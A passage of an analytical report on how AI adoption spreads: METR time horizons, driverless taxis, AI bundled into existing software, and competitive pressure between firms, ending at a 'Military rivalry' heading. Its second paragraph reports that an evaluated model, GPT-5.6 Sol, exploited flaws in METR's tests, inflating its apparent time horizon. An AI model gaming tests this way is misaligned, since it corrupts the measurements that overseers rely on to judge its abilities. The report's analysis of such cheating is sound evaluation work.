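The 17.4-hour figure is the least reliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR (2026) also reports that results have become more sensitive to the choice of statistical model. Correcting one modelling mistake in March lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

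Cheating is a bigger problem. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. Sol's 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust.

METR has no 99% horizon, the measure that would matter most for work where failures are very expensive. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

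The 80% horizons in the table are between a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizons. Ord (2025) calculated in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon if an agent had a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. One likely reason for the wider gap is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns to recognise the tasks an agent always succeeds on can delegate them long before its average success rate reaches 82%.

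Ord has since concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that horizon curves can't establish this, because the average failure rate also falls when hard jobs fail early and leave mostly easy ones. If half of all jobs are hard, with a 10% chance of failure per step, and the other half are easy, with a 1% chance, then 12% of the hard jobs and 82% of the easy ones are still on track after 20 steps. The average failure rate per step among the surviving jobs has dropped from 5.5% to 2.2%, although no job has become safer. Zhao uses METR's repeated runs to separate the two explanations. In METR's older data, the results for five leading models are evidence against a constant or declining failure rate, but this depends on assumptions that the data can't verify. In the newer data, the results vary with how METR obtained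 the human times.

Another statistical study, Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), suggests how a modest improvement could suddenly make much more work suitable for delegation. It found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model good enough for the two-minute tasks might therefore soon handle most of that range. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need, so a modest improvement would not give the most recent models a similar jump on METR's tasks.

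Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take people only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to account for ambiguous or impossible requests. These estimates differ from METR's horizons partly because METR times people who lack the context that a company's own experts have and can take much longer.

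### One weak step

An agent's average reliability can matter less than its reliability on the worst step. In economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model of production, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, the overall quality of a process equals the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together. If nine tasks have a quality of 99% and one has 50%, the overall quality is 46%. Perfecting the nine good tasks raises it only to 50%, while improving the weak one to 99% raises it to 90%.

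In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. Partial automation can therefore be useful and even raise the worker's income. It also changes the return to automating the remaining tasks, so a firm may do best to automate several tasks at once, even when the machines improve smoothly.

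The order of the tasks matters too. If people and AI alternate on six steps, the work changes hands five times, and someone may have to explain or check it each time. An agent that does all six avoids those handovers. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that it can be worth giving AI a step that a person does better if this lets AI do an unbroken series of steps. The paper also finds that, in practice, AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. This is consistent with the model, but it could also be because neighbouring steps are similar.

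Automating part of a production process can add little to total output, even when the automation works. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a robotic system took over part of a motor production line and worked for over five hours with little human help. But each motor took almost an hour to make, and most of that time was unaffected. The estimated rise in total output was 4.7% to 5.2%.

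The American telephone company AT&T found it harder to replace its operators, who once made up over half its workforce. Inventors developed mechanical call switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to how closely the operators' work was tied to nearly every other part of the business. AT&T had to adapt both the machines and its organisation before it could replace the operators.

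### Driverless taxis

Taxi automation has an unusually clear last step, which is removing the driver. Software that handles 99% of a trip saves no wages, because a driver must still be in the car for the whole journey. Once the software can handle everything, or stop safely and call for remote help, the operator can remove the driver. If reliability alone caused surges in use, driverless taxi rides should have surged soon after that.

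Use of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi service, didn't jump as soon as its cars could run without a driver. Waymo first ran cars on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat in 2017, in a suburb of Phoenix, and opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020. By May 2023 it was still providing only about 10,000 rides a week. In August 2023, California's regulator allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Waymo announced 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 100,000 that August. The permit probably contributed a great deal to this growth, though Waymo was also adding cars and opening the service to more people.

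Waymo's safety record is good, but most of it came after the company had removed the driver. Waymo's researchers studied 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and estimated that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. That distance is too short to compare deaths reliably, since the US has about one road death for every 80 million miles driven. The record may have helped Waymo win permission and customers in new cities, but it can't explain the original decision to remove the driver.

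Since 2024, Waymo's rides have grown roughly in line with its fleet. The first two rows below use the company's announcements and fleet figures from the time, and the last row uses Lautier (2026), *Robotaxis : Waymo grossit à toute allure, mais l'Europe doit encore patienter*.

| Date | Paid rides a week | Cars | Rides per car per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 100,000 | about 700 | about 140 |
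| May 2025 | 250,000 | about 1,500 | about 170 |
| September 2026 | 500,000 | about 4,000 | about 125 |

Waymo's weekly rides have risen fivefold since August 2024, when the company reported 100,000. Lautier describes a tenfold rise, but starts from 50,000 in September 2024, half of what Waymo had already reported. The fivefold rise is fast, but rides per car have not increased. If people had suddenly become much more willing to use driverless taxis, the existing cars should have become busier, unless they were already full.

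Waymo has also grown city by city, from three in September 2024 to 15 two years later. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco but only about 50 in Houston and a few dozen in Denver, where service had just started. Each new area needs vehicles, local preparation and any permission the state requires.

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, a record after a slow summer. Nearly half the miles carried no passenger. Some empty driving is unavoidable because cars have to reach the next customer, but such a large share suggests that the number of cars isn't the only limit on ridership.

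Use may still rise faster. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report that Waymo aims to expand its fleet fivefold in 14 months. Waymo recently raised \$5 billion in debt, and Lautier reports that its new vehicle costs about \$75,000 less to produce than the old one. If rides surge as a result, funding and cheaper cars will have affected the timing more than a new level of reliability.

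Software use can rise much faster after a gain in reliability, as it did with coding agents after November 2025, because nobody has to wait for new vehicles. A hospital or bank that still needs approval and new procedures is more like Waymo in 2020.

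## What happens when AI is built into software people already use?

Google began putting AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above its search results in the United States in May 2024. By that autumn they had more than a billion monthly users, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. These users only had to search Google, whereas ChatGPT, which people have to choose to open, took nearly four years to reach a billion weekly users.

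When a company adds AI to software people already use, a single update can reach hundreds of millions of people within weeks. They don't have to hear about the tool, install it or open an account, and firms that already use the software may not need to approve a new supplier. But bundling doesn't make the AI more reliable or give people a reason to want it.

### Exposure, first use, repeated use and paid use

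Suppose an update puts a button for an AI assistant in front of a billion people, 5% try it, and a fifth of those keep using it. The company could truthfully announce that the assistant reaches a billion people, that 50 million have used it, or that 10 million use it regularly. If employers pay for it, the company could also report the number of paid licences, which may include licences for people who have never clicked the button.

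How often people use the AI they see in software depends on where it appears. An AI Overview answers a question someone has just typed, so seeing it is almost the same as using it. An assistant in a word processor is useful only when the writer thinks of a job for it.

### Google Search

The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and 58% of the participants saw at least one. Participants clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. Many people seem to have read the summary and stopped there, although some of the gap may arise because summaries appear for different kinds of question.

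AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search, is better evidence of deliberate use because people have had to choose it. In the third quarter of 2026, search queries grew at their fastest annual rate in five years, but search revenue growth slowed to 12%, from 19% in the first quarter. Search Engine Journal's *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* reports that Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, attributed the slowdown first to currency movements and then to the growth of AI Mode queries, which earn less than ordinary searches.

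Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* argues that this is better evidence than earlier studies of clicks, because Google counts its own revenue and many of those studies came from vendors with a commercial interest. The article also comes from someone with a commercial interest, who sells a service that measures visibility in AI answers. Still, Google had little reason to invent an explanation that made its main business look weaker.

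Schindler also said that most AI Mode queries are additional to ordinary searches. Additional queries can't reduce revenue, so if he is right on both points, AI Mode must also be replacing some ordinary searches. Suppose people used to make 100 ordinary searches and now make 86, plus 30 AI Mode queries, of which 14 replace ordinary searches and 16 are new. If an AI Mode query earns 30% as much as an ordinary search, total queries rise by 16% while revenue falls by 5%.

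It will soon be harder to tell who has chosen to use AI. Google is merging AI Overviews, AI Mode and ordinary search results into one service, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

### Copilot in Microsoft 365 and Windows

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook and other office programs. Businesses pay for it per employee, or "seat", on top of their normal subscription. The table combines figures from Storyboard18's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Copilot usage is rising*, Tech Times' *Microsoft Copilot Adoption Surges as Enterprise AI Usage Reaches New Highs* (2026) and CNA's *Microsoft tops quarterly cloud growth estimates, easing spending concerns*. The percentages assume that the number of paid Microsoft 365 seats stayed at January's 450 million.

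| Date of announcement | Paid Copilot seats | Share of Microsoft 365 seats |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | 3.3% |
| April 2026 | 20 million | 4.4% |
| July 2026 | over 30 million | 6.7% |

Paid Copilot seats doubled in six months, and the July figure beat analysts' average forecast by about three million. But more than two years after Microsoft began selling Copilot to businesses, over 90% of the people it could reach through their office software had no paid seat.

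Seat counts also measure what employers bought, which can differ from what their staff use. The consulting firm Accenture alone agreed to take more than 740,000 seats. Microsoft publishes mainly growth rates for actual use. In October 2026 it said that daily Copilot users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, according to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*. Without a starting number, outsiders can't tell what share of seats are active. Windows Latest's *Microsoft says MS 365 Copilot is now a daily habit* (2026) points out that the Microsoft 365 Copilot app also opens ordinary Office files, so some of its daily users may not be using AI.

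Windows 11 comes with a free consumer version of Copilot. Its daily users nearly tripled in the year to January 2026, but Microsoft again gave no total, and its consumer category also includes news feeds, shopping and Windows features. Windows Latest attributes the growth to preinstallation and puts Copilot at close to 1% of the web chatbot market, a share that excludes people who use the Windows app. Even so, many Windows users evidently ignore the built-in assistant and use another one on the web.

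### Messaging apps and phones

Meta put its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, which together had more than three billion daily users. In May 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said Meta AI had a billion monthly users. That count includes people who used it only once. Some of them were probably just trying to search for a friend or a photograph, because Meta had placed the assistant in the apps' search bars.

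Google has been replacing its older Assistant on phones with Gemini, whose app had reached a billion users by October 2026. Default placement is only part of the reason. Gemini grew from 450 million to 650 million monthly users between July and October 2025, when its new image generator became a craze, as ChatGPT's had that spring.

Apple began switching on its AI features, Apple Intelligence, by default on supported iPhones in January 2025. A month earlier, the phone-resale site SellCell had surveyed people who used AI on their phones, and 73% of iPhone owners and 87% of Samsung owners said the features added little or no value. SellCell's respondents may not be typical, and phone assistants have improved since, but the survey suggests that the number of AI-equipped phones is not a reliable measure of use.

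### When an employer gives everyone an account

An employer can go further than a software company by approving a tool, paying for it and telling staff to use it. The US defence department did this in December 2025 with GenAI.mil, a website that offered its three million personnel Google's Gemini and, later, other companies' models. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that the department made use of the site mandatory.

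MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* reports that GenAI.mil passed a million unique users within two months of its launch. Officials say only about 80,000 people in the Defense Department used generative AI before that. James Mazol, a senior research official, dates that estimate to January 2025, so some of the growth may have come before the launch. Use almost certainly still surged after it, mostly with models that were already on sale elsewhere.

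The number of people who had tried GenAI.mil then levelled off at 1.7 million by early July (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), and Mazol gave the same total in late September. He also estimated that about half a million people used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). That means about 57% of personnel had tried the platform and about 17% were near-daily users. The near-daily users alone were six times the department's earlier estimate of all generative AI users.

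Other published counts are less reliable. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) describes the 1.5 million users in June as daily users, but MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD* gives the same number in July for everyone who had ever used the platform. The day after Mazol spoke, the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, claimed up to two million users a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. A weekly total can't be larger than the number of people who have ever used the platform, so at least one of the two officials was wrong.

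Evidence on what people do with GenAI.mil is mostly anecdotal. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users praised it for writing memos, making slides and drafting award recommendations, but some doubted it could do much more. Major Christopher Clark, who leads the Marine Corps' work on AI, said in July that some marines "just jump in and use it" while others were very hesitant, and that training was the key to wider use.

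The department has since sent technical experts to work inside individual units. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports the team leader's claim that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber-security job from 100 hours to 15. Nobody outside the team appears to have checked this. If the figure is right, the larger gain came from designing a tool around one unit's work, which takes much longer than handing out accounts.

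### Internet Explorer and Teams

The best-known precedent is Microsoft's campaign against the Netscape browser in the late 1990s. Microsoft included its own browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows and also persuaded internet providers to distribute it as their default. *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions* cites evidence from the US government's case against Microsoft that Explorer's share rose from 20% to 90% at providers that made it the default, and from 20% to 30% at the others.

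The difference suggests that the default accounted for as much as 60 percentage points. That could be an overestimate, because the providers that signed up may have had customers who were easier to win over, and many of the agreements also limited how much providers could promote Netscape. Switching was also harder then, because downloading a browser over a telephone line could take an hour or more.

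Explorer led for years, but Google's Chrome overtook it worldwide in 2012, even though Windows still came with Explorer and people had to download Chrome themselves.

Teams, Microsoft's chat and video-meeting program, spread more slowly at first. Microsoft added it to Office business subscriptions in 2017 at no extra charge. By July 2019 it had 13 million daily users, slightly more than its rival Slack had last reported but a small fraction of the people who already had access. In March 2020, as offices closed because of Covid-19, daily users rose from 32 million to 44 million in one week, and they reached 75 million by the end of April. Use of Zoom, which was rarely bundled with other software, also surged, so the pandemic clearly created the demand. But because Teams was bundled with Office, millions of employees could start using it that week without waiting for their firm to buy anything.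 AI assistants that sit unused in office software could spread the same way if people suddenly had a reason to use them.

### How much is preference and how much is inertia?

The best experimental evidence on defaults comes from internet search. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 American desktop users and recorded their searches through a browser extension. Nearly all of the participants mainly used Google.

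One group had to choose a default search engine and got help changing the setting. Only 1.2% of the group's Google users switched to Microsoft's Bing. If inertia were the only thing keeping people with Google, many more would have left once switching was this easy.

A second group was offered \$10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% of the Google users accepted. After that they could switch back whenever they liked, but nobody reminded them to. Of those who accepted, 66% were still using Bing after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. Allcott and colleagues asked those who had stayed why, and 38% said they preferred Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy. So of every 100 people who accepted, about 17 stayed because they had come to prefer Bing and about 19 out of inertia.

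*Google's Chrome Antitrust Paradox* (2024) asserts that most users never change defaults. In this experiment a small majority did, probably because they had a familiar alternative and had agreed to only two days.

A third group tried Bing for two weeks for payment and then had to choose a search engine. Of the Google users who had switched for \$10, 33% kept Bing. Since very few people chose Bing without trying it, much of a default's effect seems to come from what people learn by using the product. This is the most promising way for bundling to create lasting use of AI, because people who would never have installed an assistant may discover that it is good at something.

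The comparison with AI has limits, because a search default redirects something people already do many times a day. People whose default is Bing end up using it if they do nothing, but they use Copilot in Word only if they choose to. Inertia therefore increases the use of AI Overviews but reduces the use of an assistant that waits for instructions. Microsoft is now making Agent Mode, in which Copilot carries out several steps inside a document, Copilot's default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. People still have to ask Copilot for help, but this change could lead those who already do to use it for more.

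### What slows bundling down

The licence price matters most in business software. At \$30 a month per seat, a company with 10,000 employees would pay \$3.6 million a year for Copilot. If only a fifth of them used it regularly, the company would pay \$150 a month for each regular user. Companies charged by use don't pay for idle seats. The number of Copilot customers on such plans grew by more than 75% in a quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows*. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects this kind of pricing to spread more slowly outside software development.

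A company that adds AI to a product and raises the price for everyone doesn't have to persuade each customer to buy the AI, but it can provoke a backlash. In October 2025 Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft over a 45% price rise for a household subscription that now included Copilot. The regulator alleged that Microsoft had hidden a cheaper plan without AI from about 2.7 million customers. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds.

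Users can also refuse AI features. In 2024 Microsoft planned to switch on Recall, a Windows feature that takes regular snapshots of the screen so that AI can search them. Security researchers objected, and Microsoft made the feature optional and delayed its general release until April 2025. Companies rarely publish how many people turn AI features off, so it is hard to know how common this is.

Employers have their own reasons to block bundled AI, since an update can introduce it into a workplace that never agreed to it. MeriTalk relays an account from Brandon Dixon, co-founder of a security company, in which human-resources staff at a hospitality firm uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after it added Meta AI. Dixon's company sells protection against such leaks, but the risk is real. A cautious firm may disable every new AI feature until someone has reviewed it.

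Competition authorities have mostly acted too late to prevent a surge in use. Slack complained to the European Commission about Teams in July 2020. Microsoft started selling Office without Teams in Europe in 2023, and the Commission accepted binding commitments on price and compatibility in September 2025, more than five years after the complaint.

Competition authorities have moved faster on AI. Italy's authority opened an investigation into Meta AI's inclusion in WhatsApp in July 2025. That December, it ordered Meta to suspend new terms that would have kept rival chatbots off WhatsApp, and the European Commission opened a case about the same terms. In September 2025, a US judge who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search barred it from making exclusive distribution deals for its search engine or Gemini. Google may still pay phone makers to feature Gemini.

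These cases are more likely to change whose AI people use than how many people use it. Even that effect may be small if the remedy only gives users a menu of alternatives. Allcott and colleagues estimate that showing Chrome users a choice of search engines at installation would raise Bing's market share by 1.3 percentage points, while making Bing the default in every browser would raise it by 39 points. The second policy would leave users worse off by an estimated \$73 each per year, because many would stay with a search engine they liked less.

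## When does one company's adoption force others to follow?

A company that has ignored the AI in its office software may reconsider once a competitor starts using it. The company may see from the competitor's results that AI works (learning). It may also copy the competitor without seeing any results, assuming that the competitor knows something (imitation under uncertainty). Or it may expect to lose customers to a competitor that has become cheaper or faster. Only this last reason is competitive forcing in the strict sense, and it can lead a company to adopt AI even when it expects to lose money on it.

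### A game between two firms

Suppose two accounting firms share a local market. AI would cost each firm 7 and save it nothing, but a firm that adopted alone would take business worth 12 from the other. The adopter would gain 5 overall, and the other firm would lose 12. If both adopted, neither would win any business and each would lose 7.

| | B waits | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −12, 5 |
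| **A adopts** | 5, −12 | −7, −7 |

If B waits, A gets 5 by adopting and 0 by waiting. If B adopts, A loses 7 by adopting and 12 by waiting. A therefore adopts in either case, and B reasons the same way. Both end up 7 worse off than if neither had adopted, although neither has made a mistake. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

More generally, let $b$ be the business that a lone adopter takes from its rival, $c$ the cost of adopting and $g$ the saving that AI brings whatever the rival does. Each firm adopts if $b+g>c$, and both lose by it if $g<c$. The trap therefore exists when

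$$g<c<b+g.$$

If $g$ is larger than $c$, AI pays for itself and the firm has a reason to adopt even without a rival.

Now suppose that half of the business B loses goes to a third firm. A lone adopter gains only 6 and still pays 7, so its result changes from 5 to −1. Waiting is now stable, because neither firm gains by moving first. But if one firm adopts anyway, the other still does better by following, since losing 7 is better than losing 12. If a firm thinks its rival will adopt with probability $p$, it should adopt when

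$$-7p-(1-p)>-12p,$$

which means when $p$ is above one in six. Even a fairly weak rumour about a rival's plans could end the wait.

### Racing and waiting

*On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) analyses two firms that each commit at the start to an adoption date, weighing the profit lost by waiting against the falling cost of adoption. *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology* (Reinganum, 1981) shows that even identical, fully informed firms adopt one after another if the technology is worth less to each additional adopter.

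*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) drops the assumption that firms can commit to an adoption date. If one firm plans to adopt in year six, the other wants to adopt just before it, and the first then wants to move earlier still. With two firms, this continues until adopting first is no better than adopting second.

Suppose two firms each earn 10 a year if neither has adopted and 11 if both have. If only one has adopted, it earns 25 and its rival earns 5. Adopting in year $t$ costs $200e^{-0.2t}$, and the interest rate is 5%.

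| | First adoption | Second adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Firms commit to dates | Year 6.0 | Year 10.6 |
| Firms can't commit | Year 0.8 | Year 10.6 |

The race brings the first adoption forward by about five years and leaves each firm about 39 worse off, in present value, than if neither had ever adopted. But the second firm still does better to wait for the cost to fall, because catching up is worth only 6 a year. In this model, rivalry is a better explanation for an early first adoption than for a rush of followers.

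Fudenberg and Tirole also find that both firms may delay adoption if the gain from going first is small enough. If the lone adopter in the example earned 17 a year instead of 25, both firms could wait until year 19.6 and then adopt together, although they could still race to adopt earlier.

Uncertainty can have a similar effect. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) describes a model in which the first adopter reveals to everyone whether the technology works. Firms race to be first if success is likely enough, but below a certain probability each prefers to let another firm take the risk. A little good news can therefore start a race if it raises firms' estimate of success above that threshold.

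### Do firms respond to their rivals?

The classic evidence comes from *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield, 1961), which studied how twelve innovations spread among firms in four industries. Stokey (2018) lists the industries as coal, iron and steel, brewing and railways. In Mansfield's model, a firm is more likely to adopt when more of its competitors have adopted, when the innovation is more profitable and when it needs less investment. The model fitted the data well. On average, an innovation took 7.8 years to reach half the firms, but the time ranged from under one year to 15.

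Learning, copying, fear and a price cut that reached every firm at once would all produce the same pattern, so the good fit doesn't show why firms followed each other. Hoppe's survey found few studies that separated these explanations. One study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found little sign that rivals' adoption affected when a firm adopted them. Genesove's study of offset printing presses at American newspapers in the 1960s found that newspapers whose only local rival had closed were less likely to adopt the presses than those that still had a rival. This suggests that competition hastened adoption, although towns that lost a newspaper may have differed in other ways.

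Recent experiments avoid the problem of shared timing by telling a random half of firms how many of their competitors have adopted AI. Both halves face the same prices and have access to the same AI models, so any difference between them should come from the information.

In *Innovation without Borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries, telling some of them about their competitors' AI adoption. About 80% of firms had underestimated it, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). Informed firms planned to devote 10.1% of the next year's investment to AI, compared with 8.3% for the others. When a firm expected one percentage point more of its domestic competitors to invest in AI, it raised the AI share of its own investment by 0.57 percentage points. Expectations about firms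 in Germany, France and Italy had no significant effect.

Competitive forcing predicts a response only to domestic firms, since foreign firms are less likely to take a firm's customers. But this pattern also fits firms learning from each other, because firms in the same country have more in common. Baumann and colleagues found a stronger response in less concentrated markets, which favours the competitive explanation, but they warn that this comparison is statistically weak. The experiment showed no clear effect on whether firms planned to invest in AI at all. The news seems mainly to have led firms that would have invested anyway to plan to spend more.

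*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms. News of competitors' adoption raised the share of firms planning to use robots from 37.6% to 44.3%, but had no significant effect on plans to adopt AI. The estimated effects were 2.1 percentage points for predictive AI and −0.2 for generative AI, though the study was too imprecise to rule out modest gains. The effect on robot plans was, if anything, larger in more concentrated markets, the opposite of the European pattern.

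The Italian results also suggest why cascades may die out. Each extra percentage point of adoption that a firm expected from its competitors raised its own probability of adopting robots by 0.7 points. If firms saw every adoption by their competitors, an initial rise of 10 points would eventually grow to about 34. But an extra point of reported adoption raised their expectations by only about 0.4 points. At that rate, the 10 points would grow to only about 14.

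Both experiments measured plans. Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, followed German firms for a year after telling them about AI's productivity gains or its adoption in their industry. Firms became more optimistic about AI's productivity, and this made adoption more likely a year later where the respondent had the authority to decide, which is good evidence of learning. News about competitors also led firms that already used AI to cut their prices, a competitive response that doesn't require new adoption. Firms that hadn't yet adopted AI became more optimistic about their business, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of losing customers.

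### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google's response to ChatGPT is the best-known case of one company's move in AI forcing another to respond, although it concerns releasing AI rather than using it. Less than a week after the launch, Carpenter (2022) discussed the threat to Google in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* By 21 December, Google's management had declared a "code red", according to a New York Times report summarised in *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022). SiliconANGLE (2022) adds that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended meetings across the company to prioritise a response.

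Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Pichai (2023) said in *An important next step on our AI journey* that Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model Google had first shown in 2021, and that only trusted testers could use it at first. So Google already had much of the capability but had been reluctant to release it. DW's *Google to introduce AI chatbot service* (2023) linked the announcement to Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. The next day, Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that the company had made Google dance.

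Fear of losing customers clearly mattered, but Google had also learned from ChatGPT that the public wanted a chatbot despite its errors. The feared loss didn't come quickly, as Bing's share of searches worldwide rose by less than one percentage point in 2023, according to the web-analytics firm StatCounter. Google's haste also hurt it when Bard made a factual error in an advertisement and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about \$100 billion of market value in a day.

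Google released Bard quickly, opening it to the public in Britain and the United States in March 2023, but people were slow to take it up. According to figures shown in a US court, its successor, Gemini, had only nine million daily users in October 2024 and 35 million in March 2025. AI Overviews reached far more people, but they came almost 18 months after ChatGPT's launch.

By December 2025 the roles had reversed, and OpenAI's chief executive was warning about Google, as Goldman (2025) reports in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*.

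### DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and use commercially. DeepSeek charged \$2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged \$60 for o1. A week later DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly \$600 billion of market value in a day.

Some apparent responses to DeepSeek's R1 were already under way when it appeared. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January and let free users try it, but Altman had said three days before R1 appeared that o3-mini would come out in about two weeks. DeepSeek's influence is easier to see at Baidu, the Chinese search company, whose chief executive had long argued for keeping models closed. In mid-February, Baidu said it would make its chatbot free from April and release its next main model openly.

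| First move | Response | Days later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Google announces Bard | 68 |
| | Google opens Bard to the public | 111 |
| | Google adds AI Overviews to American search | 531 |
| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | Microsoft offers R1 on its cloud service | 9 |
| | Baidu says its chatbot will become free | 24 |
| | Tencent tests R1 in WeChat's search | 27 |
| Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | Altman declares a "code red" | 13 |
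| | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 | 23 |

The fastest responses used work that was already finished or nearly finished. Microsoft only had to host another company's model, and OpenAI had been developing GPT-5.2 before Gemini 3 came out. Google took far longer to change its main product.

DeepSeek's R1 spread unusually fast among Chinese organisations. All three state-owned telecoms operators had integrated it by 5 February, and within three weeks of its release the carmakers Geely and BYD had announced plans to use it. Shenzhen's Longgang district put R1 on its government network on 8 February. At least 300 hospitals had reportedly begun using DeepSeek's models by early March.

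Competitive pressure can explain only part of the adoption of DeepSeek's R1. A carmaker might lose buyers to a rival with a better voice assistant, but district governments don't compete for customers. Officials had other reasons to adopt R1, since DeepSeek's founder had met China's premier on the day of its release and the model had become a source of national pride. R1 was also free to download, which removed a cost barrier for everyone at once. Many organisations would probably have adopted it even if none of their peers had.

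Most of these announcements came without usage figures, but Tencent gave some. It added R1 to its Yuanbao chatbot in February and said that daily users rose more than twentyfold between February and March. Heavy advertising and R1's quality both contributed to the increase. DeepSeek's own app lost its early lead in China, and by August 2025 ByteDance's Doubao had more monthly users.

### Orders to use AI

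On 7 April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo telling staff he expected them all to use AI. Teams that wanted more people first had to show why AI couldn't do the work, and performance reviews would cover AI use. Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, announced similar rules three weeks later. That August, Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said he had fired engineers who, without good reason, hadn't started using AI coding tools within days of being told to.

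Duolingo's memo came three weeks after Shopify's. Duolingo may have been imitating Shopify, or the two companies may have reached the same conclusion separately, since coding tools were improving for everyone that spring. The motives in the memos are also mixed. Shopify's Lütke drew on his own experience with the tools and warned that standing still would mean failure. Duolingo's von Ahn compared AI to the company's early bet on mobile phones.

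An order to use AI can raise use quickly where staff already have access and only habit or caution holds them back. It can also distort usage figures. If reviews reward AI use, employees have a reason to use it on work that doesn't need it, as in the craze for using up tokens. An order doesn't guarantee regular use either, as the American defence department found with GenAI.mil.

Pressure from rivals may also affect what companies say more than what they do. *Caught up in the AI rat race* compares how firms rank among their peers on disclosed AI investment with how they rank on actual spending. Firms under more technological pressure from peers overstated their AI investment more. Firms that overstated it attracted more capital but were less efficient afterwards. Investors and competitors may therefore see a rush to adopt AI before much adoption has happened.

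### Military rivalry

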